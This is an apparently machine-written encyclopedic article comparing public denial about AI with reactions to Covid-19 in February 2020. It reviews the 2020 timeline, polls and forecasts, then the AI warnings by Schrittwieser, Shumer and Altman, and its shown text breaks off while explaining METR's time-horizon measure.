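# Public denial about AI and the comparison with February 2020

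## What was known in early 2020, and how people reacted

Since 2025, several people in the artificial intelligence (AI) industry have compared AI today with the Covid-19 epidemic in February 2020, just before the lockdowns. The February 2020 comparison is the claim that AI, like the disease then, is large, growing fast and widely ignored. People who make it usually mean it as a warning, and some say the public is in denial.

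The weeks between the first reports from China and the closing of American schools were more confused than the comparison with AI suggests. The comparison depends on a memory of 2020 in which the signs were clear, a few people recognized them, and nearly everyone else carried on as before. That memory is partly accurate, but some of the people who misjudged those weeks were experts with good records.

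### From Wuhan to the pandemic declaration

On 31 December 2019, the World Health Organization's China office picked up a statement about "viral pneumonia" in Wuhan (WHO 2020). On 3 January, Wuhan police reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for spreading "false rumours" about a new virus, according to the Lowy Institute's *Timeline of China's COVID-19 Response*. By 9 January, Chinese authorities had identified a new coronavirus. Chinese media reported the first death on 11 January, and Thailand reported the first case outside China on 13 January.

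On 14 January WHO tweeted that Chinese investigators had found "no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission". At a press briefing the same day it said limited transmission between people was "certainly possible". The Lowy Institute records that, on a closed conference call that day, Chinese health officials warned of a major public health event. Within a week Chinese officials confirmed that the virus was passing from person to person, and the United States had its first confirmed case. On 23 January the authorities locked down Wuhan, a city of 11 million.

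WHO's emergency committee, 15 independent experts, met on 22 and 23 January and split evenly on whether to advise a "public health emergency of international concern", the agency's formal alarm. Several members thought the information too thin for a decision that allowed only yes or no. The committee met again on 30 January, and this time WHO declared the emergency. It counted 98 cases and no deaths in 18 countries outside China. (An earlier chronology, WHO (2020), has 82 cases outside China, from that day's situation report, and 7,818 worldwide.)

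For the next three weeks the epidemic seemed largely confined to China. On 4 February, when 99% of cases were in China and 176 were elsewhere, WHO's director-general told member states that "we have a window of opportunity". By then the US had barred most foreigners who had recently been in mainland China (Congressional Research Service, *COVID-19 and China*, 2020). On 10 February the death toll reached 1,013, according to a timeline by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). This was already more than the 774 people killed in 2002 and 2003 by SARS, an earlier coronavirus. Then Italy became a centre of infection, and on 24 February experts back from a WHO mission to China warned that much of the world was "not yet ready, in mindset and materially" for the measures China had used.

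The best-known American warning came the next day, when Nancy Messonnier, who managed the CDC's response, told reporters that the agency expected the virus to spread within the US. She said the question was no longer if this would happen but when, and that "disruption to everyday life may be severe" (CDC, 2020). She had told her children the same over breakfast, and had called the local school superintendent to ask about plans for online teaching. The country then had 14 confirmed cases, not counting 43 among people the government had flown home from Hubei province and from a cruise ship.

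Other officials contradicted her within hours. The health secretary, Alex Azar, said that the disease was "contained", and the president's economic adviser, Larry Kudlow, said much the same on television. The University of Alabama's day-by-day record, *Museum of America in the Pandemic Year, 2020*, includes both remarks and shows that the Army's medical intelligence centre raised its pandemic warning from a probable crisis to an imminent one on the same day. Public health experts called the conflicting statements dangerous, according to Yeager's *Government's Mixed Messages on Coronavirus Are Dangerous*. The same University of Alabama record shows that on 27 February US share indexes fell by 4.4% and Azar told Congress that the immediate risk to the public remained low.

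At the CDC (2020) briefing on 28 February, Messonnier said that nobody yet knew how a patient in California had caught the virus. The first reported US death followed on the 29th. The world case count passed 100,000 on 7 March. On 11 March, when there had been more than 118,000 cases in 114 countries and 4,291 deaths, WHO called the outbreak a pandemic and complained of "alarming levels of inaction". The same day, President Trump announced a ban on most travel from 26 European countries, and on the 13th he declared a national emergency. New York City's schools shut on the 15th, and California told its residents to stay at home on the 19th. By 4 April the world had more than a million confirmed cases.

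### Why the numbers moved so suddenly

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period of time, and its doubling time is how long it takes to double. Epidemics tend to grow exponentially at first because each infected person infects more than one other, and each of those does the same.

Suppose a town has 100 cases, and the number doubles every 3 days. After 30 days it has doubled ten times, so the town has 100 × 2^10, or 102,400, cases. This fits a rule of thumb from the epidemiologist Kucharski, in *Exponentially counterintuitive*, that ten doublings multiply a number by about a thousand. On day 15 the town has only 3,200 cases, about 3% of the day-30 total, and half of that total arrives in the last three days.

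Cases really did grow at roughly the pace in this example. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) report in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* that US cases doubled every three days in March 2020. Their participants mostly thought the growth was linear. In *March 11 Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update For Startups*, the technology investor Gil (2020) noted that Italy had gone from 450 cases to 10,000 in under two weeks. That is about four and a half doublings, or one every two to three days.

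No epidemic can grow exponentially forever, because it runs out of people to infect. Once some of the people a patient meets have already had the disease, the patient infects fewer new people, and growth slows. The usual simple model is the logistic curve, or S-curve, in which the number of cases grows exponentially at first, then more slowly, and levels off at a limit. If N is the number of cases so far, K the limit and r the initial growth rate, then new cases per day are r × N × (1 − N/K). While N is tiny compared with K, the term in brackets is almost 1 and growth is almost exponential. As N approaches K, that term shrinks to zero. New cases per day peak at the inflection point, when N is half of K, and then fall.

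Here is the same town with and without a limit of one million people:

| Day | Unlimited doubling | Logistic curve, limit of 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 15 | 3,200 | 3,190 |
| 30 | 102,400 | about 93,000 |
| 40 | about 1.03 million | about 508,000 |
| 60 | about 105 million | about 991,000 |

With a limit of one million cases, the inflection point falls at about day 40. With a limit of ten million, it falls at about day 50, but the count on day 15 only rises from 3,190 to 3,199. No health department counts cases precisely enough to detect that difference. Early figures can therefore show how fast an epidemic is growing, but almost nothing about where it will stop. Real epidemics also slow because people stay at home and governments order closures, which this model leaves out. That happened in Wuhan long before the city ran out of people to infect.

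### What Americans thought in February

In a poll of Americans on 13–18 February 2020, the health policy organisation KFF (2020) found that 87% knew there were cases of the virus in the US and 56% had heard or read a lot about it. A majority, 55%, were concerned about a widespread American outbreak, and 43% were concerned that they or a relative would fall ill. But only 19% had changed travel plans or had bought or worn a mask, and 69% thought the government was doing enough.

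Between 3 and 16 February, Gallup (2020) found that 36% of respondents were very or somewhat worried about being exposed to the coronavirus, almost exactly the level for SARS in 2003. An unusually high 77% were confident that the government could handle an outbreak, compared with 67% for swine flu in 2009 and 58% for Ebola in 2014. People were more worried about flu than about the new virus. In AP-NORC's *Few Americans Worry about Coronavirus Infection* (2020), a survey of 1,074 adults, 45% were at least somewhat worried that they or a relative would catch the coronavirus, and 63% were worried about flu, according to the breakdown in Becker's Hospital Review's *Flu scarier than coronavirus for Americans, February poll finds*.

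In early 2020, most people knew about the virus and many were uneasy, but people did not act on it or consider that the government might not cope. "Widely ignored" is therefore not quite the right description.

When Gallup (2020) asked again between 2 and 13 March, worry had risen to 60% and confidence in the government had fallen to 61%. The two surveys are not perfectly comparable, because the February question mentioned deaths in Asia. Worry rose far more among Democrats, from 26% to 73%, than among Republicans, from 30% to 42%. By then Americans had seen deaths at home and a falling stock market, so they could be alarmed without reading a growth curve.

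### "Worry about the flu"

Much of the reassurance in the press came from comparing the virus with influenza. Big Think quoted a BuzzFeed line, "Don’t worry about the new coronavirus, worry about the flu", and similar advice from Axios, which told people who were panicking but hadn't had a flu shot that they had it backwards. In a January article by KFF Health News, one doctor joked that influenza needed a scarier name, and another said the coronavirus caused anxiety because it was new and came from an exotic place. Mother Jones (2020) ran a flu comparison at the end of January and changed the headline on 26 March, with a note that the article had reflected CDC guidance at the time.

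The comparison was correct for that week. Flu had killed more than 10,000 Americans that winter, and the coronavirus had killed no one in the country. But flu came back every year at a roughly familiar size, while cases of the new disease were multiplying, and comparing current totals leaves out that growth.

Other writers tried to explain the fear itself. A 1 February opinion piece in the Anchorage Daily News (2020) attributed part of it to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging a danger by how easily examples come to mind. Quartz quoted the New York Times, where the psychologist David DeSteno said people were "more worried than we need be".

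The most careful argument that people were overreacting was a late-February column for Bloomberg Opinion by Cass Sunstein, a law professor known for his work on behavioural economics. He wrote about "probability neglect", the tendency to ignore how likely an outcome is when it is frightening. In an experiment he described, people would pay a median of $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock, and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, the medians were $1 and $18. He concluded that most people in North America and Europe had little reason to worry about catching the virus, and that officials should tell them the odds.

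The psychology was sound, and the personal risk was probably low for most readers on the day the column appeared. But Sunstein opened by granting that nobody could specify the size of the threat. UnHerd published a reply arguing that without knowing the size of the threat, nobody could know the fear was exaggerated, and that overreaction is rational when a risk is both uncertain and able to multiply. Sunstein did allow that the disease might not be contained, but in that case he mainly worried that people would be more afraid than the risk warranted.

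Not all of the press was dismissive. Messonnier's warning was widely reported, and at the end of February Reason's *Coronavirus* answered the question of whether to panic with "Media say yes, experts say no". The harshest accounts of the coverage also draw on its worst examples. Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020), by the blogger Scott Alexander, cites a Vox tweet ("Is this going to be a deadly pandemic? No.") and points to a list of similar highlights. Such a list proves that prominent outlets mocked people who were worried, but it can't show how common the mockery was.

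### What the forecasters expected

Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's prediction tournaments. On 20 February, a group of them put the chance that WHO would report more than 200,000 cases a month later at 3%. *New blog*, from the Winton Centre, a Cambridge centre for risk communication, reports that they saw no reason to change this two weeks later. By 13 March they had raised it only to 13%, according to Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020). They gave an 86% chance to a total between 100,000 and 200,000, down from a peak of 96% in early March. Good Judgment Open's public version of the question, *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020), closed on 19 March with the answer "More than 200,000".

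The 3% is understandable, because nearly all the cases on 20 February were in China, where growth was slowing under lockdown. The world total therefore looked like an S-curve close to its top. Outbreaks were just beginning in Italy, Iran and elsewhere, but they were still too small to show in the total. The 13% is harder to defend. WHO's count on 12 March was 125,288, up by about 7,000, or 6%, in a day. Eight more days at that rate would have brought it to just under 200,000, almost at the threshold, and testing was expanding.

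Specialists did not do much better on near-term case numbers. A survey of experts on 17 February, described by McAndrew, asked whether the US would have at least 100 confirmed cases by 1 April; it had around 200,000 by then. In mid-March, another group of experts predicted the US count for 29 March, and their prediction was too low by a factor of six, according to Hot Air (2020), a conservative blog. Few of their stated ranges contained the true figure. Part of the error may reflect how fast testing grew, since the number of confirmed cases depends on how many tests are done.

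Some experts recognised early how serious the outbreak could become. In mid-February, a Harvard epidemiologist told the Wall Street Journal that a pandemic was likely and that, if one happened, it would probably infect 40% to 70% of people worldwide within a year. Daily Kos reprinted the remark. McAndrew and Reich (2020) pooled disease modellers' predictions in March and April, and the consensus was 150,000 to 250,000 US deaths by the end of the year, with close to a million considered plausible.

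### The people who took alarm early

Some people in the technology industry worried about the virus sooner than most Americans. In February, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz put a sign on its doors asking visitors not to shake hands. Recode reported on the industry's fears on 13 February. Stanford Global Health (2020) summarised the article by saying that local officials considered the virus contained. Vice, which also covered the sign, described the business leaders involved as having "no medical expertise to speak of", and correctly noted that the CDC's guidelines did not include avoiding contact with people without symptoms.

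Companies also took precautions that cost them money. Amazon was among the first to withdraw from the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona, which the organisers then cancelled. Engadget's *Coronavirus bursts Big Tech’s bubble* (2020) reported that fourteen companies pulled out of a security conference in San Francisco in the last week of February. The conference went ahead, and on its second day the city declared a state of emergency. In early March the investment firm Sequoia Capital warned the start-ups it had funded about falling business activity, in a note whose full title described the virus as the "black swan" of 2020 (Sequoia's *Coronavirus* (2020)).

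Opinion changed within about two weeks. On 5 March, a columnist in The Japan Times (2020) recalled that people had heckled Andreessen Horowitz for its sign, and that it had been easy to attribute the precaution to Silicon Valley's self-importance. The columnist now wondered whether people who analyse data for a living had noticed something.

By spring, some commentators were writing about who had been right. The investor Graham (2020) argued that journalists and politicians had felt safe saying the virus was no worse than flu because most of their predictions are never checked, but predictions about an epidemic are tested within weeks. In *On “armchair epidemiology”*, the computer scientist Aaronson gave, in capital letters, an example of advice that might have served people well, which was to ignore the official pronouncements and listen to contrarian nerds and tech tycoons. Many people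 who now make the February 2020 comparison come from the same circles, and it reminds them of being laughed at and then proved right.

People remember those who worried in early 2020 because the pandemic came. Nobody has counted the people who stocked up on masks for Ebola or Zika and turned out not to need them. The handshake sign is good evidence that some non-experts reacted sensibly to a real danger, but this selection effect makes it weaker evidence that the same people can reliably identify the next one.

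### How obvious was it?

The case figures available in February 2020 were poor. Early that month the CDC sent out its own test kits, and a New York laboratory that received some of the first ones found the results "untrustworthy". On the day of Messonnier's warning, only 12 state and local health departments could test. Doctors were also looking mainly at people who had travelled to affected areas or had been in contact with a known case. Messonnier could say that there was "no spread in the community", but doctors following that rule could hardly have found any. The day after her warning, California confirmed a case with no traceable source, and on 29 February the CDC widened its criteria to anyone with a severe respiratory illness.

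The definition of a case also changed in mid-February, when official counts began to include patients diagnosed by symptoms as well as those with a positive laboratory test. Petropoulos and Makridakis, who were publishing live forecasts that month, complained in *Forecasting the novel coronavirus COVID-19* (2020) that such changes made it harder to draw firm conclusions.

Past outbreaks also gave people reason to stay calm. SARS, bird flu, Ebola and Zika had all caused alarm, but none had shut down daily life in the United States. For decades, someone who predicted that each new outbreak would fade would have been right nearly every time.

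By the end of February, however, officials and scientists were warning the public. WHO had declared an emergency a month before, an epidemiologist had said in a national newspaper that a pandemic was likely, and the CDC had told families to ask about school closures. So a number of qualified people foresaw that the disease would spread, but its severity was not foreseeable. Messonnier told reporters that community spread in the US might be "reasonably mild" or very severe, and that the CDC did not know which. The agency was planning for the severe case, and she hoped people would look back and feel over-prepared.

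Alexander's diagnosis in Slate Star Codex was similar. He blamed journalists for treating an uncertain danger as no danger, not for failing to predict the pandemic, which he thought was hard to do. A man UnHerd interviewed that April similarly said that governments did not need to have foreseen the pandemic, but they "should have taken action on it anyway".

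## The comparison of AI with February 2020

The comparison has three well-known versions. A researcher at Anthropic made it in September 2025, the head of a small start-up in February 2026, and the head of OpenAI that April. They all recall the same few weeks of 2020 but draw different lessons from them.

### Schrittwieser's blog post

Julian Schrittwieser worked on game-playing programs at Google DeepMind before he joined the AI company Anthropic. In *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, a short post on his blog, he wrote that talk of an AI "bubble" reminded him of the early weeks of Covid-19. As he remembers it, anyone who extended the trend could see when the pandemic would come and how big it would be, while politicians and journalists still treated it as remote or local. He thought people were now making the same mistake about AI when they saw a model get something wrong and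 concluded that AI would never do the job properly, or when they chatted with two successive models, noticed little difference, and decided that progress had stopped.

Schrittwieser relied on two sets of measurements. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. GDPval, a test from OpenAI, compares AI's work with that of experienced professionals. Schrittwieser extended both trends and forecast that models would work alone for an eight-hour day by mid-2026, that at least one would match experts across many industries by the end of 2026, and that models would often beat experts by the end of 2027. METR's later measurements can test the first forecast.

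He asks the reader only to trust a long trend over commentators' impressions. But he remembers 2020 as simpler than it was. People could not tell from the early case counts how big the epidemic would become, and even the superforecasters badly mispredicted the next month.

### Shumer's essay

Matt Shumer made the comparison famous in an essay of about 5,000 words that he posted on X on 10 February 2026. He is the chief executive of OthersideAI, which makes the writing assistant HyperWrite. He told New York Magazine that he wrote the essay for his parents after trying to explain AI to them over the Super Bowl weekend, according to QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn’t Trying to Scare You* (2026), which reprints part of the interview. GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI had released a few days earlier, had alarmed him.

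Fortune ran a shortened version, *Something big is happening in AI*, the next day. In it, Shumer (2026) asks readers to think back to February 2020, when a person stockpiling toilet paper seemed to have spent too long in a strange corner of the internet. About three weeks later, he writes, the entire world had changed. He says AI is in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than Covid.

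His main evidence is his own job. He tells the AI in plain English what app he wants, leaves his computer for four hours and comes back to find the work done better than he would have done it himself. The AI writes tens of thousands of lines of code, opens the app, clicks through the buttons and fixes what doesn't work. A couple of months earlier, he was still correcting it as it worked. He writes that people in technology are "not making predictions", because all this has already happened to them.

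That is true of his own work, if he describes it accurately. But most readers cared about his next claim, a prediction that law, finance, medicine, accounting and other professions are about to have the same experience. He supports it by citing people who build AI, who expect it to take one to five years, and the managing partner of a large law firm, who uses AI for hours every day and finds it significantly more capable every couple of months.

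Shumer's original essay is bolder than the version Fortune printed. Kahn (2026), in *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers*, quotes Shumer's view that it will probably take less time than the one to five years, while in the Fortune text he expects only "more disruption, and soon". The Fortune version also omits some public data. In the original, *Something Big Is Happening*, Shumer (2026) cites METR's finding that the length of task AI can complete doubles roughly every four to seven months, and describes GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model that was "instrumental in creating itself".

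Shumer grants that anyone who tried ChatGPT in 2023 or early 2024 and found it unimpressive was right at the time, but he says the models have since become "unrecognizable". He thinks so few people have noticed because most use free versions that are more than a year behind the paid ones, which he compares to judging smartphones by using a flip phone. The gap was probably smaller than he says, at least for ChatGPT, since OpenAI had given free users limited access to GPT-5 in August 2025. His broader point, that people judge AI by outdated tools, doesn't depend on the exact figure, and people with no AI product to sell make it too. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, the historian Bregman makes nearly the same comparison, using a 2007 BlackBerry, about people who judge today's models by GPT-3.5.

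Shumer repeats a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and adds that many in the industry think this is conservative. He thinks AI could be capable of causing "massive disruption" by the end of 2026, though the effects would take some time to spread through the economy. He thinks this wave of automation differs from earlier ones because AI improves at all kinds of mental work at once. A factory worker could retrain for an office job, but AI is also getting better at whatever people might retrain for now. He concludes that nothing done on a computer is safe in the medium term.

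Most of the advice is practical. Readers should pay $20 a month for Claude or ChatGPT, select the strongest model in the settings, and give it real work, such as a whole contract or a client's tax return. Doing this for an hour a day for six months, he says, would put them ahead of 99% of the people around them. They should also save money, be careful about new debt, and lean towards work that depends on trust, physical presence or a licence. He also tells parents to rethink the standard advice about good grades and a stable profession.

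This fits awkwardly with the forecast, because if AI soon does most of what people do on a computer, skill in using it protects them only for a while. Shumer admits that even the kinds of work he expects AI to displace more slowly only "buy time" and are not "permanent shields". He also describes the benefit as a competitive one. He tells readers that the person who does three days' analysis in an hour will be the most valuable in the room, and that this advantage disappears once everyone has worked this out. By contrast, someone who stayed at home early in 2020 also protected other people, and the protection grew as more people did it.

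Shumer was more cautious in interviews. He told New York Magazine that AI might not affect people "in a year, but at some point it will", according to QOSHE. In a conversation summarised by TBPN Digest's *Matt Shumer on his 50M-view AI essay* (2026), he said the impact would depend on the role and on how quickly companies deploy AI, with junior lawyers at risk in the near term while partners might thrive. These claims are easier to defend, but they describe something less like February 2020, when the entire world changed in three weeks.

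### How people received it

Kahn counted more than 55 million views in 24 hours. QOSHE put the figure at 73 million by the Thursday morning, and carries the magazine's warning that X's numbers are not always reliable. Advisor Perspectives' *AI Panic Ignores Important Evidence* (2026) reported that it had passed 80 million by the following week. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, so far fewer people will have read the 5,000 words. The timing helped, because investors were already selling shares in software and finance companies whose products AI looked likely to replace.

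Tens of millions of people passed around the essay in which Shumer complains that hardly anyone is paying attention to AI. That reach doesn't refute him, because in February 2020 most Americans had also heard of the virus and few had changed their plans. But "widely ignored" has to refer to what people do about AI, since they had certainly heard the warning.

Many critics accepted part of Shumer's essay. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, agreed that AI can complete long, complex tasks at record speed but called nearly everything else in the essay irresponsible. Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, had written a book predicting that AI would transform knowledge work by 2029. He thought Shumer might be "directionally right" but was wrong to expect other professions to follow programming so quickly, mainly because legal advice, unlike software, can't be tested automatically.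 Techdirt's *If You’re Going To Defend AI And Whine About Its Critics* recommended the post and asked AI's defenders to be honest about its harms.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, was harsher. In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, he called the post "a masterpiece of hype" in the style of old direct-mail advertising. He told Kahn that Shumer gave no data showing that AI can write whole complex apps without errors, and didn't mention that METR reports results for both 50% and 80% success rates. Few businesses want a system that fails half the time. Both criticisms are fair. METR's data can show that models are improving quickly, but not that Shumer's apps were "usually perfect".

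Readers also argued about who had written the essay. Shumer said that he had given an AI model articles he admired, had it interview him for over an hour, and used it to work on the phrasing. Some readers dismissed the essay for that reason. According to Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?*, the Washington Post columnist Megan McArdle argued instead that if "AI-generated word salad" could persuade so many people that AI would be enormously disruptive, that was a reason to believe it would be. The essay's reception is some evidence that AI can help to write persuasive prose, but very little evidence of how AI will affect other work, such as accounting.

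### Altman's walk through San Francisco

On 6 April 2026 OpenAI published policy proposals about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed them at an online event. In the transcript, *Sam Altman on Building the Future of AI* (OpenAI, 2026), Altman recalled that OpenAI's researchers had become obsessed with Covid in late January or early February 2020. They watched the numbers every day, planned to work from home and put copper on some of the door handles, and a journalist mocked them for it.

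One cold night, expecting a lockdown, he went for a last long walk through the city. He looked through the windows of bars and restaurants and saw people breathing in each other's faces. He and one other man were wearing masks, and they nodded to each other. He said he had not felt that way so acutely until now. AI models have "already hit some level", but society has not digested them yet.

Schrittwieser is mostly concerned with what AI will be able to do if the trend continues. Altman, by contrast, thinks a large change has already happened inside the models but hasn't yet reached everyday life, much as a virus can be in a city before anyone has been diagnosed. On that view, the effects could be large even if progress slowed tomorrow.

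He suggested that working on exponential growth makes people better at recognising it. OpenAI's researchers may well be an example, but disease experts also work with exponential growth, and those surveyed in February 2020 still badly underestimated it.

Altman asked for public debate, arguing that political systems decide better when they have had more time to discuss the options, though he allowed that OpenAI might be wrong or "hit some wall". The proposals included portable benefits, help for workers changing jobs, new taxes, and a system for reporting AI incidents like the one airlines use for near misses. Another speaker, OpenAI's chief futurist Joshua Achiam, drew a different lesson from Covid, which had shown how much everyone depended on supply chains. He wanted society to find and repair such weaknesses before AI exposed them, which would be worth doing even if AI progress is slow.

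### Older images of the same warning

Well before 2025, people were comparing AI with a disaster that bystanders ignore. In a 2017 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, argued that there would be no "fire alarm" for advanced AI, meaning no signal that would make it socially acceptable to react.

Soon after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compared AI to a tsunami. He returned to the comparison in the foundation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026). In 2022, he writes, it was as if the sea had drawn back eerily far while most people on the beach carried on as before. By February 2026, he thought most of them had left the beach. He now criticized "tsunami optimists", who accept that a wave is coming and expect to ride it out in a high-rise. He says people repeatedly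 underestimate AI progress because of "exponential blindness".

The fire alarm, the retreating sea and the epidemic suggest different things about what people can do. A fire alarm warns everyone at once, and Yudkowsky argues that nothing will do this for AI. WHO's emergency declaration in 2020 was quite like an alarm, but most people carried on as before. A retreating sea clearly warns anyone who knows that a tsunami follows, but nobody can stop the wave, so the only sensible response is to run. That makes it a poor image for people who want to slow AI down, because companies build AI and could build it more slowly. An epidemic suits them better, since governments and ordinary people did change the course of COVID-19.

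Warnings that AI could cause extinction have also compared its risks to those of pandemics. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement, quoted by the blog fromjason and signed by many leading researchers, that called for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside "pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories were comparing how bad the outcomes could be, without claiming that AI is growing like an epidemic or that the public has failed to notice, so someone could accept either this comparison or the February 2020 one and reject the other.

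### The argument in five premises

Nobody quoted above sets the argument out in full. Put together, it looks like this:

1. AI capability is growing exponentially.
2. People misjudge exponential growth.
3. For that reason, the public is not reacting to AI.
4. The effects will reach nearly everyone, and suddenly.
5. Acting early pays, even if the warning may turn out to be wrong.

The conclusion is that people should act now. Shumer uses all five premises. Schrittwieser argues for premises 1 to 3 and says little about what to do. Altman relies most on premise 5, though he also expects progress to continue.

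Premise 3 claims that the public isn't reacting and that the reason is that people misjudge growth. Bregman offers a bit of evidence for the first claim, writing that no major news site put Mythos, an Anthropic model with powerful hacking abilities, on its front page the day it was announced. But editors can pass over a story for many reasons, and people can fail to react to AI because they have thought about it and disagree, or because they are worried but see nothing useful to do.

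Premise 4 provides most of the urgency. If the effects arrived over twenty years, people could completely misjudge the growth and still have time to adapt once they saw the first results. The growth doesn't need to be exponential, because steady progress could also cause a sudden change if employers started replacing staff once AI became slightly cheaper than a person. Shumer's image of rising water that has reached your chest also fits water that rises at a constant rate.

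A person can find each premise likely and still doubt that all of them are true. Someone who gives premises 1 to 4 an 80% chance each, and treats them as independent, should give only a 41% chance that all four are true (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41). Anyone defending premise 5 then has to show that a 41% chance is enough to justify acting. It could easily be enough for a small precaution. It would be much harder to justify leaving a profession or halting an industry on those odds.

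The five premises also don't imply any particular action. Shumer concludes that people should learn the tools, and OpenAI concludes that governments should prepare the economy. Control AI, a campaign group that uses the extinction statement, wants to stop companies from building superintelligence. Each conclusion needs a further premise about which action helps. The actions can also conflict, because millions of new $20 subscriptions from people learning the tools would give AI companies more money to build the next models. In February 2020 people disagreed about how much to do, but they generally agreed that preparing for the virus meant avoiding infection.

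### What an analogy can show

To argue from analogy is to predict that one case will probably have the same outcome as an earlier case because the two share certain features. In the 1960s, the philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished the similarities between two cases from the causal links within each. A similarity supports a prediction only if it helped cause the outcome in the known case and no important difference prevents the same effect in the new one.

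In 2020, the rise in infections did harm directly. Infected people infected others, some became seriously ill, hospitals filled up, and governments closed schools and workplaces. AI models are becoming more capable, but people and companies have to put them to use before that changes anyone's life. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, objects that Covid was "indifferent to human institutions", whereas AI has to pass through markets, regulation, purchasing departments and liability rules. Il Sole 24 Ore's *'Something big is happening on Ai, like Covid'. The post goes viral* reported a similar view among sceptics, who thought the pandemic analogy overstated the speed of the change. Weeks, in *Fact checking AI claims*, accepts that capabilities are advancing fast but still calls the analogy "fundamentally wrong".

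If these critics are right, premise 4 is false, or at least the word "suddenly" in it is wrong, but premises 1 and 2 could still be true. People often argue as though they had to accept or reject the whole comparison, which is probably why they keep repeating the same arguments.

The analogy works quite well against one common argument, that more people would be worried if AI were really about to change everything. In February 2020 most people were calm even though a large change was weeks away, and their calm was not evidence against it.

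But the public's calm was not evidence for the alarm either. To use invented numbers, suppose that small groups of technical people have raised 20 alarms over the years, that 2 were justified, and that the public stayed calm about all 20. Someone who hears a new alarm and sees a calm public should still think it has a 2 in 20 chance of being justified. Only something that differs between justified and unjustified alarms can change that estimate. Shumer overlooks this in his remark about the "this seems overblown" phase, since people also say that about alarms that are overblown.

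Comparing AI today to February 2020 assumes much of what needs proving. One could equally compare it to swine flu in 2009 or Ebola in 2014, two alarms that never shut down daily life in the United States. Choosing between these comparisons requires evidence of how fast AI is improving and how quickly people are adopting it, and the analogy adds little to that evidence.

### Do the speakers' interests matter?

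Shumer runs an AI company and invests in others, Altman runs OpenAI, and Schrittwieser works for Anthropic. According to Mediaite, Tim Rice of the conservative site The Daily Wire summed up Shumer's essay as a "guy who sells AI tools" telling people that the only way out was to buy AI tools. Nahman wrote in *The "world" according to AI pushers* that her chest had tightened as she read the essay, before she learned that Shumer had previously exaggerated how well his own models performed. On the day of Altman's talk, Fortune reported that critics considered OpenAI's policy ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

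The usual reply is that people who profit from a claim can still be right. Pellon (2026) made this reply to the writer Cory Doctorow in *The Conflation Problem*, two weeks before Shumer's essay. She argues that if the same AI systems had been developed with modest investment and dull press coverage, the evidence about what they can do would be the same. She also points out that railways worked even though there was a huge financial bubble in them.

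This is right, but it helps some of the speakers more than others. Schrittwieser relies on published measurements that anyone can check, so his employer hardly matters, except that he chose which graphs to show. Readers can't inspect the apps in Shumer's account of his working Monday, so they have to decide how far to trust him, and it is reasonable to consider what he sells and whether he has exaggerated before. Altman's case depends partly on models that OpenAI had not yet released, so outsiders could not see what may have been the best evidence of the three.

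Rajat objects more sharply in *Something Big Is Being Sold* that the remark about free tools makes Shumer's argument unfalsifiable, because anyone who disagrees can be told they haven't bought the right product. Shumer comes close to this when he writes that people who still think progress is hitting a wall haven't used current models, have an incentive to play them down, or are remembering 2024. That leaves no room for an informed and honest critic, and Kahn at least seems to be one. But the claim about the tools themselves is easy to test. A sceptic can pay $20, try the best model for a month on work they know well, and report what happened.

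TBPN Digest reports that Shumer is backing infrastructure companies such as Etched and AgentRelay, and betting that companies that help different AI models work together will profit. This gives him a reason to exaggerate, but it also suggests that he believes AI will matter as much as he says. Telling the public that a product will take their jobs is an odd way to sell it, and could easily lead to regulation. Critics also have reputations at stake. Marcus, for example, has spent years arguing that language models are overrated.

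The technology companies that took precautions against the virus in February 2020 mostly lost money by doing so, and warning others sold none of their products. By contrast, a warning about AI that ends with advice to subscribe can help sell a product, so it should count for less until someone checks it.

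## Whether AI capabilities are growing exponentially

The first premise of the February 2020 comparison is that AI capability is growing exponentially. Testing it requires a measure with no upper limit. Most AI tests give a percentage score, which can't pass 100, so a graph of scores eventually flattens however fast the models improve. METR instead measures models by how long people take to do the tasks the models can complete. Schrittwieser and Shumer both relied on METR's figures, and much of the technical argument since has been about what those figures mean.

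### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, describes a set of 228 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each task comes with complete instructions and, in most cases, a program that checks whether the answer is right.

Next, METR finds out how long each task takes a human expert by paying professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (If one expert needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours.) When nobody has finished a task, or METR has too few usable timings, it uses an estimate instead.

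Each AI model then attempts every task several times. METR uses logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, to relate the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time. The result can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human expert needs. METR chooses h and β separately for each model so that the curve best matches that model's successes and failures. When t equals h, the formula gives 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

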